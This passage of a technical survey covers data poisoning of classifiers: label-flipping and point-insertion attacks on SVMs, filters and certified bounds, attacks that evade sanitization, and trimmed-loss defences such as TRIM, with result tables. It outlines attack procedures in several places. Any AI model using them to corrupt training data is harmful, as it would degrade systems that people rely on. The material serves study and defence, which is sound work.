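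Xiao, Biggio and colleagues addressed the tuning problem by choosing *C* and γ through cross-validation, which tests each setting on data held out of training. They used 500 training and 500 test examples from each of the dna, acoustic, ijcnn1, seismic and splice datasets. With 20% of the labels flipped, all four attacks raised the error to nearly 50%, while random, nearest-first and furthest-first flips barely raised it to 30%. The correlated-clusters attack was the most damaging overall, with almost 50% error on dna and seismic under the RBF kernel. On acoustic and ijcnn1, alfa and alfa-tilt did about as well with much less computation.

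Flips near the boundary do little harm because an SVM already tolerates some mistakes there. Distant flips were effective against linear SVMs but not RBF ones, and the hinge loss suggests why. A flipped example with a margin of −9 has the same loss as ten examples on the boundary, so a linear SVM may misclassify several borderline examples to reduce that one loss. An RBF boundary can bend around a distant flip without changing much elsewhere. The same flexibility helps an attacker who chooses flips for their combined effect. On artificial data with a curved boundary, the correlated clusters attack raised the error of an RBF SVM from 2.5% to 21.75% with 10% of the labels flipped.

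An error near 50% at 20% flips is higher than Bshouty and colleagues' 2η, or 40%. As with SpamBayes, that figure does not cap the error of a learner that minimises something other than disagreements, in this case hinge loss. (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues attribute the other bound, η/(1 − η), to random label noise. It belongs to malicious noise.)

### The attacker who knows everything

These experiments assume that the attacker knows the whole training set, the learning algorithm and its settings, and can flip any label as easily as any other. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues made these assumptions to measure the worst case and left weaker attackers to future work. In their examples of real access, the attacker is a user of a shared spam filter who mislabels her own messages, or a user of PDFRate, an online malware detector that asks people to confirm its verdicts. Such an attacker controls some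 labels but probably can't choose the most damaging ones from the entire set. The experiments show that flipping certain combinations of labels among a few hundred training examples can be very harmful, but they don't show whether a real attacker could find those combinations and change those labels.

Goldblum and colleagues describe a 2017 attack that did not need some of this knowledge. It chose which labels to flip by gradient ascent and worked against linear models the attacker could not inspect, including SVMs and logistic regression.

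### Inserting points instead of flipping labels

An attacker who may add examples has a different search problem. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, crafted new training points by gradient ascent on the classifier's validation error, its error on a separate set of clean examples. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, set out the steps:

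1. Copy an example from the class under attack and flip the copy's label.
2. Calculate how the validation error would change if the copy's features moved slightly, and move them a small fixed distance in the most harmful direction.
3. Update the SVM and repeat until the error hardly changes.

The starting point has to lie well inside the attacked class. If it is too near the boundary, its weight may become 0, and then small movements don't change the SVM and the search stalls.

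The attacker starts with essentially a duplicate of an existing point with its label flipped, then changes its features to increase the validation error. Because features vary continuously, the attacker can use gradients directly, without alfa's relaxation. The search can still stop at a local peak, since the validation error has many. The attacker must also control both the features and the label of the new point, which may look odd to anyone who inspects it, whereas a label flip leaves the input unchanged.

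The choice of kernel affects point insertion and label flipping differently. With a linear kernel, an inserted point with larger features can pull harder on the boundary, as in the nearest-mean example. The RBF kernel never exceeds 1, which limits the direct pull of any single point. Earlier work on robust statistics had recommended bounded kernels for this reason. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues found that bounded kernels do not help against label flips, because the attacker does not need extreme features, and that a nonlinear kernel can make the classifier more vulnerable.

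### Correcting the kernel for noise

According to Goldblum and colleagues, Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov poisoned SVMs in 2011 by flipping training labels, both at random and by deliberate choice. Alongside these first attacks, they proposed the first defence, a correction to the kernel that assumes each label has been flipped independently with the same probability μ.

In its weighted-sum form, the SVM's training objective contains the labels in products $y_i y_j k(x_i, x_j)$, and the correction replaces each product with its average over random flips. If each label flips independently with probability μ, the labels of two different examples both flip or both stay with probability $(1-\mu)^2 + \mu^2$. Otherwise their product changes sign, so the average is $(1-2\mu)^2$ times the original product. At μ = 0.2, the correction shrinks these terms to 36% of their size. Terms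 with *i* = *j* don't change, because a label multiplied by itself is always 1. They penalise large weights on single examples, so the corrected SVM spreads its weight over more examples. *Infinity-norm support vector machines against adversarial label contamination* addresses the same concern, that an SVM depends on a subset of its training examples, with a different countermeasure.

An attacker who chooses which labels to flip violates the assumption that flips are independent. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert adapted alfa to the corrected SVM and found that the SVM resisted random flips, but chosen flips still greatly degraded its performance.

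### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, proposed sanitizing the labels before training. For each example, the defender finds a fixed number of nearest neighbours in the training set. If the share of neighbours with the most common label reaches a threshold between 50% and 100%, the example receives that label. They expected an aggressive attacker to flip examples far from the decision boundary, where most neighbours would have correct labels and the method would therefore correct the flipped ones.

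The rule depends on most labels among nearby examples being correct. If an attacker flips seven of the ten labels in a tight group, a rule with a 60% threshold will change the three correct labels to match the false ones. Near the boundary, where the classes mix, the rule can also change correct labels even without an attack.

### FLORAL: training against flips

Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, train the SVM against a simulated attacker. Their method, FLORAL, repeats these steps for hundreds of rounds:

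1. Rank the training examples by their current weights $\alpha_i$ and take the top group, twice as many as the number of flips allowed.
2. Flip the labels of a random half of that group.
3. Adjust the weights by one gradient step on the flipped data, then project them back to values that satisfy the SVM's constraints.

Because the simulated attacker repeatedly flips the labels of the most influential examples, training makes the model rely less on any one of them. If the data are already poisoned, some of these flips restore true labels, though on one dataset the method reversed only 25–35% of the poisoned labels. Bal and colleagues prove that the weights converge if they start close enough to an equilibrium of this game, but the proof does not bound the test error. Separate work produced certificates for kernel models.

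They report clean accuracy and robust accuracy, which here means accuracy on correctly labelled test data after training on poisoned labels. They tested on Moon, an artificial dataset with two features and 500 training examples, and on IMDB film reviews, with 20,000 training examples. For IMDB, the SVMs used features from RoBERTa, a language model they had fine-tuned on the reviews. The table gives final accuracy with RBF kernels, averaged over five runs, for one kernel setting on each dataset.

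| Training labels | Ordinary SVM | Noise-corrected kernel | Neighbour relabelling | FLORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, clean | 96.8% | 94.0% | 88.1% | 96.6% |
| Moon, 10% flipped | 90.0% | 86.8% | 89.4% | 90.7% |
| Moon, 20% flipped | 77.1% | 75.8% | 77.1% | 86.5% |
| Moon, 25% flipped | 71.7% | 69.3% | 72.1% | 76.8% |
| IMDB, clean | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| IMDB, 25% flipped | 88.9% | 88.6% | 87.7% | 89.0% |
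| IMDB, 40% flipped | 85.8% | 85.2% | 70.6% | 86.4% |

FLORAL loses almost no clean accuracy here and helps most on Moon when 15–25% of labels are flipped. The older defences rarely beat an undefended SVM, even though Bal and colleagues matched the defences' settings to the actual level of poisoning. With 40% of labels flipped on IMDB, relabelling was 15 points less accurate than using no defence, possibly because false labels had become the majority in some neighbourhoods. Relabelling's loss of clean accuracy on Moon is less certain, since it lost none under two other kernel settings. FLORAL's lead on Moon also depends on the kernel setting. Under one of these other settings, with 25% of labels flipped, Curie, a filter that removes suspicious points by clustering, reached 74.4% accuracy and FLORAL reached 72.0%.

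On IMDB, FLORAL gains little over an ordinary SVM. Bal and colleagues emphasise the comparison with RoBERTa, whose accuracy fell to 77.2% when 40% of labels were flipped, 9.2 points below FLORAL. But replacing RoBERTa's own classifier with a plain SVM recovers 8.7 of those points.

These attacks were also weaker than the ones from 2015. On Moon, the researchers flipped the examples furthest from a linear boundary, a strategy that Xiao, Biggio and colleagues had found ineffective against RBF kernels. On IMDB, they chose flips by their influence on RoBERTa, not on the SVM. An undefended SVM still classified 86% of reviews correctly with 40% of its labels wrong. Bal and colleagues also tested FLORAL on Moon and MNIST against alfa, alfa-tilt and a flipping attack by Paudice and colleagues, and again reported higher robust accuracy. These tests did not include correlated clusters, the most damaging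 attack in the 2015 experiments, and they acknowledge that the defence may do less well against other attacks.

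## Outlier removal with an error bound, and the attacks that evaded it (2017–2018)

A defence that withstands one attack can still fail against another, as RONI did against the focused attack. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) tried to limit the damage from all possible attacks within a budget. Their defender removes outliers from the training set and then trains a linear classifier on the remaining data. They used an SVM in their experiments.

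The attacker adds poisoned examples, choosing both their features and their labels, but cannot change the clean ones. The budget ε is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. The attacker knows the clean data and the defender's whole procedure.

### The sphere and slab filters

Both filters start from the mean of each class. The sphere filter discards an example if it lies too far from the mean of the class on its label. The slab filter looks only at the line through the two class means, and discards an example that lies too far from its own class's mean along that line. If $\mu_y$ is the mean of class *y* and $\mu_{-y}$ the mean of the other class, an example (*x*, *y*) passes both filters when

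$$\|x - \mu_y\| \le r_y \quad \text{and} \quad \big|\langle x - \mu_y,\ \mu_y - \mu_{-y}\rangle\big| \le s_y.$$

The thresholds $r_y$ and $s_y$ set how strict the filters are. The inner product on the right is the example's displacement along the line times the distance between the means.

Suppose the data has two features, and the means of classes A and B are at (−2, 0) and (2, 0). The sphere filter removes examples more than 3 from the mean of their labelled class, and the slab filter removes those displaced more than 1 from that mean along the line between the two means. If the attacker copies a typical A example at (−2, 0) and labels it B, the sphere filter removes it because it is 4 from B's mean. A B-labelled example at (−0.5, 0) is only 2.5 from B's mean, so it passes the sphere filter although it is on A's side of the midpoint, but the slab filter removes it. A B-labelled example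 at (2, 2.9) passes both filters because it is 2.9 from B's mean and displaced only at right angles to the line.

The sphere limits an attacker less when there are many features. Suppose the class means are still 4 apart, but the examples also vary along 400 features unrelated to the class, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. An ordinary example then lies about 10 from its class mean (the square root of 400 × 0.25), so a sphere large enough to keep ordinary examples also contains the mean of the other class. An attacker can move a poisoned example this whole distance in one direction, while an ordinary example's distance is spread over all 400 features.

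### Bounding every attack at once

Like alfa, the 2017 method simplifies the two-level problem by changing the attacker's goal. Steinhardt and colleagues replace the test loss with the training loss on the clean and poisoned examples together. Because no example has a negative loss, this combined loss is at least as large as the loss on the clean examples alone.

Let $D_c$ be the *n* clean examples, $D_p$ the poisoned ones, *F* the region that the filters permit, $\ell$ the hinge loss on one example and *L* the total over a set. The worst combined loss is

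$$M = \max_{D_p \subseteq F}\ \min_{\theta}\ \tfrac{1}{n} L(\theta;\, D_c \cup D_p).$$

Here the attacker moves first and the learner trains on the result. Swapping the minimum and the maximum lets the attacker see the model before choosing the poison. This can only help the attacker, so the swapped problem gives an upper bound:

$$M \le \min_{\theta}\Big[\tfrac{1}{n} L(\theta;\, D_c) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F} \ell(\theta;\, x, y)\Big].$$

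The swap also simplifies the attacker's choice. Against a fixed model, the best attack just repeats the one permitted example with the highest loss.

Every model θ gives a valid bound, but some bounds are tighter. Suppose a model has an average hinge loss of 0.02 on the clean data, and no permitted example has a loss above 0.5 under it. With a 10% budget, its combined loss is at most 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.07, whatever the attacker adds. Training picks the model with the lowest combined loss, so the trained model's combined loss is at most 0.07, and its loss on the clean examples cannot be higher. A misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the trained model misclassifies at most 7% of the clean training examples.

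To find a model with a tight bound, Steinhardt and colleagues use online learning, in which a model updates after each new example. Each round has three steps:

1. Find the permitted example with the highest loss under the current model, and add it to a list.
2. Calculate the bound that the current model gives, and keep the lowest bound so far.
3. Move the model a small step in the direction that reduces its clean loss plus ε times its loss on the new example.

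After ε*n* rounds, the list is an attack that uses exactly the budget. Training on it gives a combined loss that an attacker can achieve, which is a lower bound on *M*. The gap between the two bounds is at most the learner's average regret, which is its average loss over the rounds minus that of the best single model in hindsight. Average regret shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds increases, so on a large dataset the attack nearly matches the upper bound. The argument requires a convex loss, so it does not apply to neural networks.

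### What the bound assumes

The step from *M* to test error assumes that the clean training loss is close to the test loss. Enough data and a limit on the model's weights can ensure this, but the two losses can differ widely on a small dataset. Dogfish has only 1,800 training pictures of dogs and fish, each described by 2,048 features from a neural network. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attacked an unfiltered classifier on Dogfish with 3% poison. The error rose to 31.8% on the test pictures but only to 6.5% on the clean training pictures. Part of this gap arose because the attacker could see the test pictures, but a bound on training loss would still not have reflected most of the rise in test error.

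The bound also assumes that the filters remove no clean examples, although Steinhardt and colleagues suggest thresholds that could remove 30% of the data. It therefore leaves out any accuracy lost by filtering out clean data. Suya and colleagues later measured this loss for a combination of the two filters. Without any attack, filtering raised the error from 1.2% to 2.4% on MNIST-1-7 (the digits 1 and 7 from MNIST), from 0.8% to 1.2% on Dogfish, and from 2.9% to 3.2% on the Enron spam data.

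The guarantee's most important assumption is that the filter is fixed, so the attacker cannot influence it. An "oracle" that knows the true class means would be such a filter, but no real defender has one. If the defender estimates the means from the poisoned data, the attacker can shift the filter. If the two classes are equally common and the attacker puts all the poison at one spot in one class, a 3% budget makes up 5.7% of that class and moves its mean 5.7% of the way towards the poison. A 30% budget moves the mean 37.5% of the way, and the poison can then lie 1.6 times the intended radius from the true mean. The line between the means also turns, and the slab turns with it.

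For filters fitted to poisoned data, the swap still gives an upper bound, but the proof that an attack nearly reaches that bound no longer holds. Steinhardt and colleagues could only estimate the bound. They tried many random ways of dividing the poison among four locations and solved an optimisation problem for each.

Some defenders have a small clean dataset that the attacker cannot alter, like the trusted pool that RONI needs. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) analyses distance and slab filters built from such a set, and gives geometric conditions under which no amount of poison can lead the learner to the attacker's chosen model.

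Computing the 2017 bound requires the clean data, which a defender under attack does not have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend using it to compare defences at the design stage. The bound is an approximate guarantee over the data distribution, not a certificate for individual test points.

### Images that resisted and reviews that did not

Steinhardt and colleagues applied the sphere and slab filters together. The table gives the test errors from their experiments.

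| Dataset | Class means used by the filters | Budget | Clean error | Highest error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | True | 30% | 1% | At most 4% |
| Dogfish | True | 30% | 1% | At most 4% |
| IMDB | True | 3% | 12% | 23% |
| MNIST-1-7 | Estimated from poisoned data | 30% | 1% | 40% |
| Dogfish | Estimated from poisoned data | 30% | 1% | 22% |

With the true means, the bound limits the error to 7% on MNIST-1-7 and 10% on Dogfish, even at a 30% budget. With estimated means, the attacks at 30% were far more harmful, but Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image datasets for budgets up to 5%. On IMDB, by contrast, 3% poison nearly doubled the error even when the filter used the true class means.

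Kearns and Li's older limit from learning theory provides a baseline for these numbers. A budget of ε corresponds to a malicious noise rate of η = ε/(1 + ε), at which their limit, η/(1 − η), equals ε. On the worst distribution, 30% poison would therefore force a 30% error on any learner that outputs a fixed rule. MNIST-1-7 is evidently far from the worst distribution, and the oracle has information that Kearns and Li's learner lacks. On IMDB, 3% poison added 11 points of error, nearly four times what the limit makes unavoidable, so most of the damage comes from weaknesses in this learner and its filters.

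Steinhardt and colleagues attribute the weakness to the number of features. IMDB has 25,000 training reviews and 89,527 distinct words, most of which have little to do with whether a reviewer liked the film. Such words enlarge the permitted region without moving the classes apart, as in the example with 400 unrelated features.

The attack on IMDB may also have been weaker than the best possible one, because word counts have to be whole numbers and the researchers could only approximate the best whole-number attack. This left a large gap between the attack and the upper bound. On the image data, where this problem did not arise, their attack did much more damage than a simpler one that inserted copies of clean examples with the opposite label wherever the filters allowed it.

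*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) rejects both filters as unviable because they failed on IMDB. That goes too far, because they worked well on the digits at small budgets. A defender still needs to know which kind of dataset they have.

### Poison placed inside the limits

The same three researchers then designed attacks to pass five common filters, in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018; journal version 2022). The defender fits each filter to the mixture of clean and poisoned data and removes the most suspicious 5% of points in each class. The attacker adds at most 3%, so a filter that always ranked poison as the most suspicious would remove most or all of it.

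| Filter | What it discards | Why the poison passed |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere | Examples far from their class mean | The attacker stayed within the radius |
| Slab | Examples far along the line between the means | The attacker stayed within the slab |
| Nearest neighbours | Examples whose fifth-nearest neighbour is distant | Poisoned examples were one another's neighbours |
| Main directions of variation | Examples that a few common directions describe badly | A cluster of poison can become one of those directions |
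| Loss | Examples that a model trained on all the data fits badly | The model had learned to fit the cluster |

The sphere and slab filters depend on class means, which hardly move at a 3% budget, so the attacker can work out the filters' limits in advance and search for the most harmful examples inside them. The other three filters respond to small groups of examples. They are good at catching isolated oddities such as recording errors, which occur independently of one another. But a single attacker can place poisoned examples together. In a group of a hundred nearly identical strange emails, each has many close neighbours and so does not look isolated.

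Koh and colleagues proved that concentrating the poison at two locations, one per class, need not weaken an attack on a linear SVM or logistic regression. If the permitted region for each class is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, an attacker can use two such locations to produce any model that scattered poison can produce, with no more poison. Under the hinge loss, each poisoned example with a loss above zero contributes to the gradient in proportion to its features, so moving several such examples of the same class to their average position leaves their total contribution unchanged. The theorem treats the region as fixed and allows fractions of an example, so it is only approximate for real filters. Removing exact duplicates would not stop the attack, because the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy.

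The loss filter was harder to evade because it removes examples with high loss, and the 2017 attack repeatedly picks the permitted example with the highest loss. Even an improved form of that attack raised the error on Enron only to 10.0% when the defender used this filter. The 2018 version first chooses a bad model that the attacker wants the defender to learn, then uses only poison that this model fits well. If training ends up near that model, the poison has a low loss and passes the filter.

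With 3% poison, the strongest attack raised the error from 3% to 23.7% on Enron and from 12% to 29.2% on IMDB. Koh and colleagues judged each attack by whichever of the five filters limited it most, so choosing a different filter would not have helped the defender. They tested the filters one at a time, although the attacker aimed to pass them all. Another of their attacks raised the error from 1% to 8% on Dogfish but had no appreciable effect on MNIST-1-7, in line with the 2017 results.

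These attackers knew the clean training set, the test set and the defender's loss function. The loss filter worked much better when the defender switched to a different loss or trained with a single pass over the data. Later defences apply a similar test repeatedly during training. The poisoned emails and reviews were lists of word counts that need not correspond to readable text, so a person looking at them might well have noticed the attack.

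Koh and colleagues adapted the label flips of Xiao, Xiao and Eckert by inserting test examples with false labels, and found this far less effective than attacks that also choose the features. A flipped example keeps the features of its true class, so it often lies far enough from the class it is labeled as for sphere and slab filters to remove it.

In the Enron experiments with the sphere filter, stronger regularisation (a larger penalty on large weights) generally increased the error. Regularisation limits the influence of any single example, but a more constrained model cannot fit both the poison and the clean data well, so it makes some of its mistakes on the clean data.

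### Which data are hard to poison

Suya and colleagues asked why the same attacks do much more damage on some datasets than on others. They first found the best possible attack in a simple case with one feature and two equally common classes. Each class is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the means are *d* apart, and the attacker can insert any value between −*u* and *u*. Training determines only where the classifier's boundary lies and which class it predicts on each side.

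The best attack uses at most two kinds of example, one at each end of the range with the wrong label. If the budget and the range are large enough, this poison reverses the classifier. Otherwise it moves the boundary some distance *s* from the midpoint, and the error becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Phi\!\left(\frac{2s-d}{2\sigma}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Phi\!\left(\frac{-2s-d}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. Take σ = 1 and a shift of *s* = 1. If the means are 2 apart, the error rises from 15.9% to 26.1%. If they are 6 apart, it rises from 0.1% to 1.1%, because few examples lie in the strip that the boundary crosses. Greater separation also makes the classifier harder to reverse, while a wider range makes it easier.

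For linear classifiers in general, Suya and colleagues proved only an upper bound on the error after an attack. The bound is the clean model's loss plus ε times a loss that grows with the size of the permitted region. It is essentially the 2017 bound, evaluated at the clean model instead of the best model.

To compare real datasets, they score every example with the clean model's weights. Separation is the distance between the two classes' average scores, spread is the standard deviation within the classes, and region size is the range of scores permitted examples can have. The table shows results for linear SVMs trained without a filter, except on IMDB. The attacks on IMDB were too slow to rerun, so the rise in error comes from Koh and colleagues' experiment, which used a filter. Suya and colleagues give this rise as 19.1 points, but the errors Koh and colleagues report imply 17.3. Adult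 is a census dataset.

| Dataset | Clean error | Rise with 3% poison | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ region size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2% | 2.4 points | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 points | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 6.6 points | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 points | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| IMDB | 11.9% | 17.3 points | 2.57 | 0.002 |

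The two ratios account for the broad contrast found in 2017 between MNIST-1-7, which scores high on both, and IMDB, which scores low on both. IMDB's permitted region is about 500 times as wide as the separation between its classes. Clean error predicts vulnerability to poisoning poorly by comparison. When Suya and colleagues removed the 3% of Enron emails nearest the boundary, the clean error fell to 0.2%, but poisoning still raised the error by 33.1 points.

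The ratios match the finer ordering of the datasets less well. IMDB has a smaller ratio of separation to region size than Enron, yet its error rose less, even when both datasets were filtered (17 points against Enron's 21 in Koh and colleagues' experiments). Adult fits the spread ratio only because the table leaves out test examples that the clean model already misclassified. Suya and colleagues reason, fairly, that a rise in error counts only new mistakes. But with those examples included, Adult's spread ratio drops to 1.45, below IMDB's 1.95, although poisoning barely affected Adult. Its region ratio stays fairly high either way, at 0.18 with all the examples.

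Filtering is a better test because it changes the permitted region but not the classes. With sphere and slab filters, the region ratio rose from 0.05 to 0.12 on Dogfish and from 0.01 to 0.11 on Enron, while the spread ratios did not change. The two datasets then had almost the same region ratio, but 3% poison still added 25.6 points of error on Enron, compared with 4.3 on Dogfish. The smaller region helped on both datasets but could not offset the heavy overlap between Enron's classes. This also suggests why these filters did so little for text.

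Suya and colleagues claim only a correlation. The error increases in their table come from the best attacks available to them, which may not be the strongest possible. For unfiltered MNIST-1-7 at 3% poison, the strongest attack reached an error of 3.6%, while their approximate upper bound was 20.1%. For Dogfish, the figures were 8.7% and 34.9%. Stronger attacks could still do more damage on datasets that now look safe.

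Better features can improve both ratios. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to separate trucks from ships in CIFAR-10, using features from several neural networks. As the networks improved, both ratios rose and poisoning increased the error less. The correlation between each ratio and the increase in error was −0.98. The attacker could poison only the linear classifier's training data, so the protection depends on the feature network having been trained on clean data.

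## Training on the examples with the lowest loss (2018–2019)

The loss filter that Koh and colleagues evaded scores each training example only once, using a model that the poison may already have distorted. Several defences from 2018 therefore alternate between fitting a model and discarding the examples it fits worst.

*Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (Shen and Sanghavi, 2018) traces the idea to least trimmed squares, which the statistician Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1984. This method is for regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class. It minimises the squared errors on a fixed number of examples and ignores the rest. Its breakdown point, the share of bad data needed to push the estimate arbitrarily far from the truth, approaches one half when it keeps just over half of the examples. If more than half of the examples are bad,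 they can form the better-fitting group themselves. Ordinary least squares has a breakdown point of zero, because a single extreme value can move the estimate anywhere.

The same idea works with any loss. If the defender keeps a share α of the *n* training examples, the trimmed-loss problem is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \min_{S:\ |S| = \lfloor \alpha n \rfloor}\ \sum_{i \in S} \ell(\theta;\, x_i, y_i),$$

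where *S* is the set of examples kept. Either half of this problem is manageable alone. For a given model, the best set contains the examples with the lowest loss, so sorting finds it. For a given set, finding the model is ordinary training. But the defender knows neither, and there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to keep 80 examples out of 100. Shen and Sanghavi cite earlier work showing that the exact problem is hard in general, even for linear regression. Practical methods alternate between the two easy steps, much as alfa does on the attacker's side.

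### Two cases by hand

Estimating a mean is the simplest kind of regression. The model is one number, and each value's loss is its squared distance from that number. Suppose a defender has five values, suspects that one is bad, and keeps four.

If the clean values are 2, 2, 3 and 3 and the poisoned one is 10, the mean of all five is 4. The 10 is furthest from that mean, so the defender drops it and gets a new mean of 2.5, the mean of the clean values. The 10 is also furthest from the new mean, so the next round drops it again and the mean stays the same.

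If the honest values are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the bad one is 4.5, the mean of all five is 2.9. The honest 1 is 1.9 away from that mean and the bad value only 1.6, so the defender drops the 1. The other four average 3.375, which is even farther from the 1, so the procedure keeps the same four values and stops. The clean mean is again 2.5, so the error is 0.875 with trimming, compared with 0.4 without it. A more thorough search would not help, because 3.375 is the exact solution to the trimmed-loss problem. The four values kept have a total squared error of 3.69, compared with 5 for the four honest values.

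An attacker can raise this second estimate the most by choosing a value just below 5, because exact trimming discards anything above 5. This brings the trimmed mean to almost 3.5, so trimming limits the error to about 1. Without trimming, the error grows without limit as the bad value increases, but the bad value has to reach 7.5 to cause an error that large. If the system already rejects values above 7, the worst-case error is therefore smaller without trimming.

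The result can also depend on the starting point. Suppose the good values are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the bad value is 6. A defender who starts from the mean of all five, 3.2, drops the 6 because it is farthest away and recovers the correct mean, 2.5. A defender who starts from 2, 3, 4 and 6 gets a mean of 3.75. The 6 is 2.25 away from that mean and the 1 is 2.75 away, so the defender keeps leaving out the 1 and never drops the 6.

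### TRIM: poisoned regression

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, used trimming to defend linear regression. Their attacker adds *p* examples to *n* clean ones, choosing both the features and the value to be predicted. The defender knows *p*. Their algorithm, TRIM, works as follows:

1. Pick *n* of the *n* + *p* examples at random and fit a model to them.
2. Calculate every example's error under this model, and keep the *n* examples with the smallest errors.
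3. Refit the model to those examples, and return to step 2 until the loss stops changing.

TRIM can drop an example in one round and select it again in the next. Neither selection nor refitting can raise the loss on the kept examples, and the number of possible subsets is finite, so the algorithm always stops. In the experiments it needed a few dozen rounds at most. It may stop at a local minimum, like the one that keeps the 6.

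For the exact solution, Jagielski and colleagues prove a bound that holds whatever the attacker adds. Take least squares without regularisation, and let *E* be the average squared error of the best model on the clean data. The clean examples are one of the sets that the defender could have kept, so the total error on the set actually kept is at most *nE*. At most *p* of those examples are poisoned, which leaves at least *n* − *p* clean ones. Their average error is therefore at most

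$$\frac{n}{n-p}\,E.$$

If the attacker adds 20% to the clean data, this is 1.25*E*.

The bound doesn't cover the clean examples that trimming has discarded. In the case with the bad 4.5, *E* is 1.25 and the bound is 1.67. The three clean values that remain have an average squared error of 0.81. Including the discarded 1 raises the average to 2.02, which is 1.6 times *E* and above the bound. Jagielski and colleagues argue that when *p* is small, the error on the kept clean examples should be close to the error on all the clean examples. This is optimistic, because the kept examples are the ones the model fits best.

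They tested TRIM on three datasets: doses of the blood thinner warfarin, interest rates on loans, and house prices. Their strongest attacks multiplied the error of an undefended model by up to 155.7. In the warfarin data, 20% poison changed patients' predicted doses by a median of 139% under one regression method. With TRIM, the error on test data was at most 1% higher than that of a model trained on clean data. In one case on house prices it was 6.4% lower, perhaps because trimming also removed some unusual but legitimate examples. A house-price model using RONI, the earlier spam defence, did 18% worse than one with no defence, because a single example had too little effect for RONI to measure.

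These results are strong against the attacks tested, but Jagielski and colleagues optimised those attacks against undefended regression and gave TRIM the exact number of poisoned examples. Their theorem does cover an attacker who plans for trimming, with the gap already described.

### Iterative trimmed loss minimization

Shen and Sanghavi extended the procedure to any model that a developer can retrain, including neural networks. They noticed that early in training, a network is usually more accurate on correctly labelled examples than on wrongly labelled ones, although it can memorise both later. Their method trains on all the data, keeps the share α with the lowest loss, retrains on that share, and repeats. TRIM instead starts from a random subset. For networks, they also restart from random weights each round so that an early mistake does not carry over. In the first rounds, they stop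 training early, before the network has memorised much.

They prove a theorem for linear models, assuming that an honest output is a linear function of the features plus random noise and that the attacker corrupts only the outputs, not the features. The clean share must exceed an unspecified threshold, and α must be below the clean share. Every large enough subset of the examples must also vary in all directions, so that it determines the model well. Given enough data, each round then at least halves the distance between the estimated and true parameters, up to a term that grows with the noise in the honest outputs.

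For example, if the first estimate is 8 away from the true parameters and the noise term is 0.1, the bound on the distance falls to 4.1, then 2.15, then 1.175, and approaches 0.2. The method converges faster than this when the bad outputs are random instead of arbitrary and the noise is small.

More data does not remove the noise term. The theorem does not guarantee that the estimate is consistent, meaning that it approaches the truth as the dataset grows, and simulations by Shen and Sanghavi show that it is inconsistent. With large noise, the error stopped falling as they added examples. In a dataset of any size, some bad outputs lie close enough to the fitted line that trimming keeps them, just as it kept the 4.5 among widely spread honest values.

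Corrupting only the outputs in regression corresponds to flipping labels in classification. But a classifier's labels are not a linear function plus noise, so the evidence for neural networks trained on flipped labels is experimental.

### Random and systematic label errors

Shen and Sanghavi corrupted the labels of CIFAR-10 in two ways. With random errors, each affected image received any of the nine wrong labels with equal probability. With systematic errors, all affected images in a class received the same wrong label, as might happen if annotators confused two classes. The table compares ordinary training on all the data, iterative trimming with α set 5 percentage points below the true share of clean labels, and training on only the correctly labelled images.

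| Errors | Correct labels | Ordinary training | Iterative trimming | Clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30% | 49.6% | 64.7% | 85.8% |
| Random | 50% | 64.7% | 82.5% | 89.3% |
| Random | 70% | 73.6% | 88.2% | 90.7% |
| Random | 90% | 86.1% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| Systematic | 60% | 62.0% | 81.0% | 90.1% |
| Systematic | 70% | 73.5% | 87.1% | 90.7% |
| Systematic | 80% | 80.2% | 89.3% | 91.3% |
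| Systematic | 90% | 86.6% | 90.0% | 91.7% |

These scores are now outdated, and even in 2018 the network was not the best available. It reached 92.4% accuracy on the full clean dataset, while other groups reported about 96% for their networks. The differences between the columns are more informative than the scores themselves. With 70% of labels correct, trimming recovered about 85% of the accuracy lost to random errors and 79% of the accuracy lost to systematic ones. With 30% correct, it recovered 42%.

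Even when 70% of labels are wrong, random errors leave the correct label as the most common one in each class, because they are spread over nine other labels. Systematic errors all give a class the same wrong label. If more than half of the cat images were labelled "dog", that label would fit the class best, and trimming would tend to discard the correctly labelled cats. The tests with systematic errors stopped at 40%, below that point.

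Some competing methods needed a set of images with verified labels. With 40% of labels randomly wrong, MentorNet reached 88.7% accuracy with 5,000 verified images and 77.6% without any. Iterative trimming reached 86.1% without any, an advance for defenders who have no trusted data.

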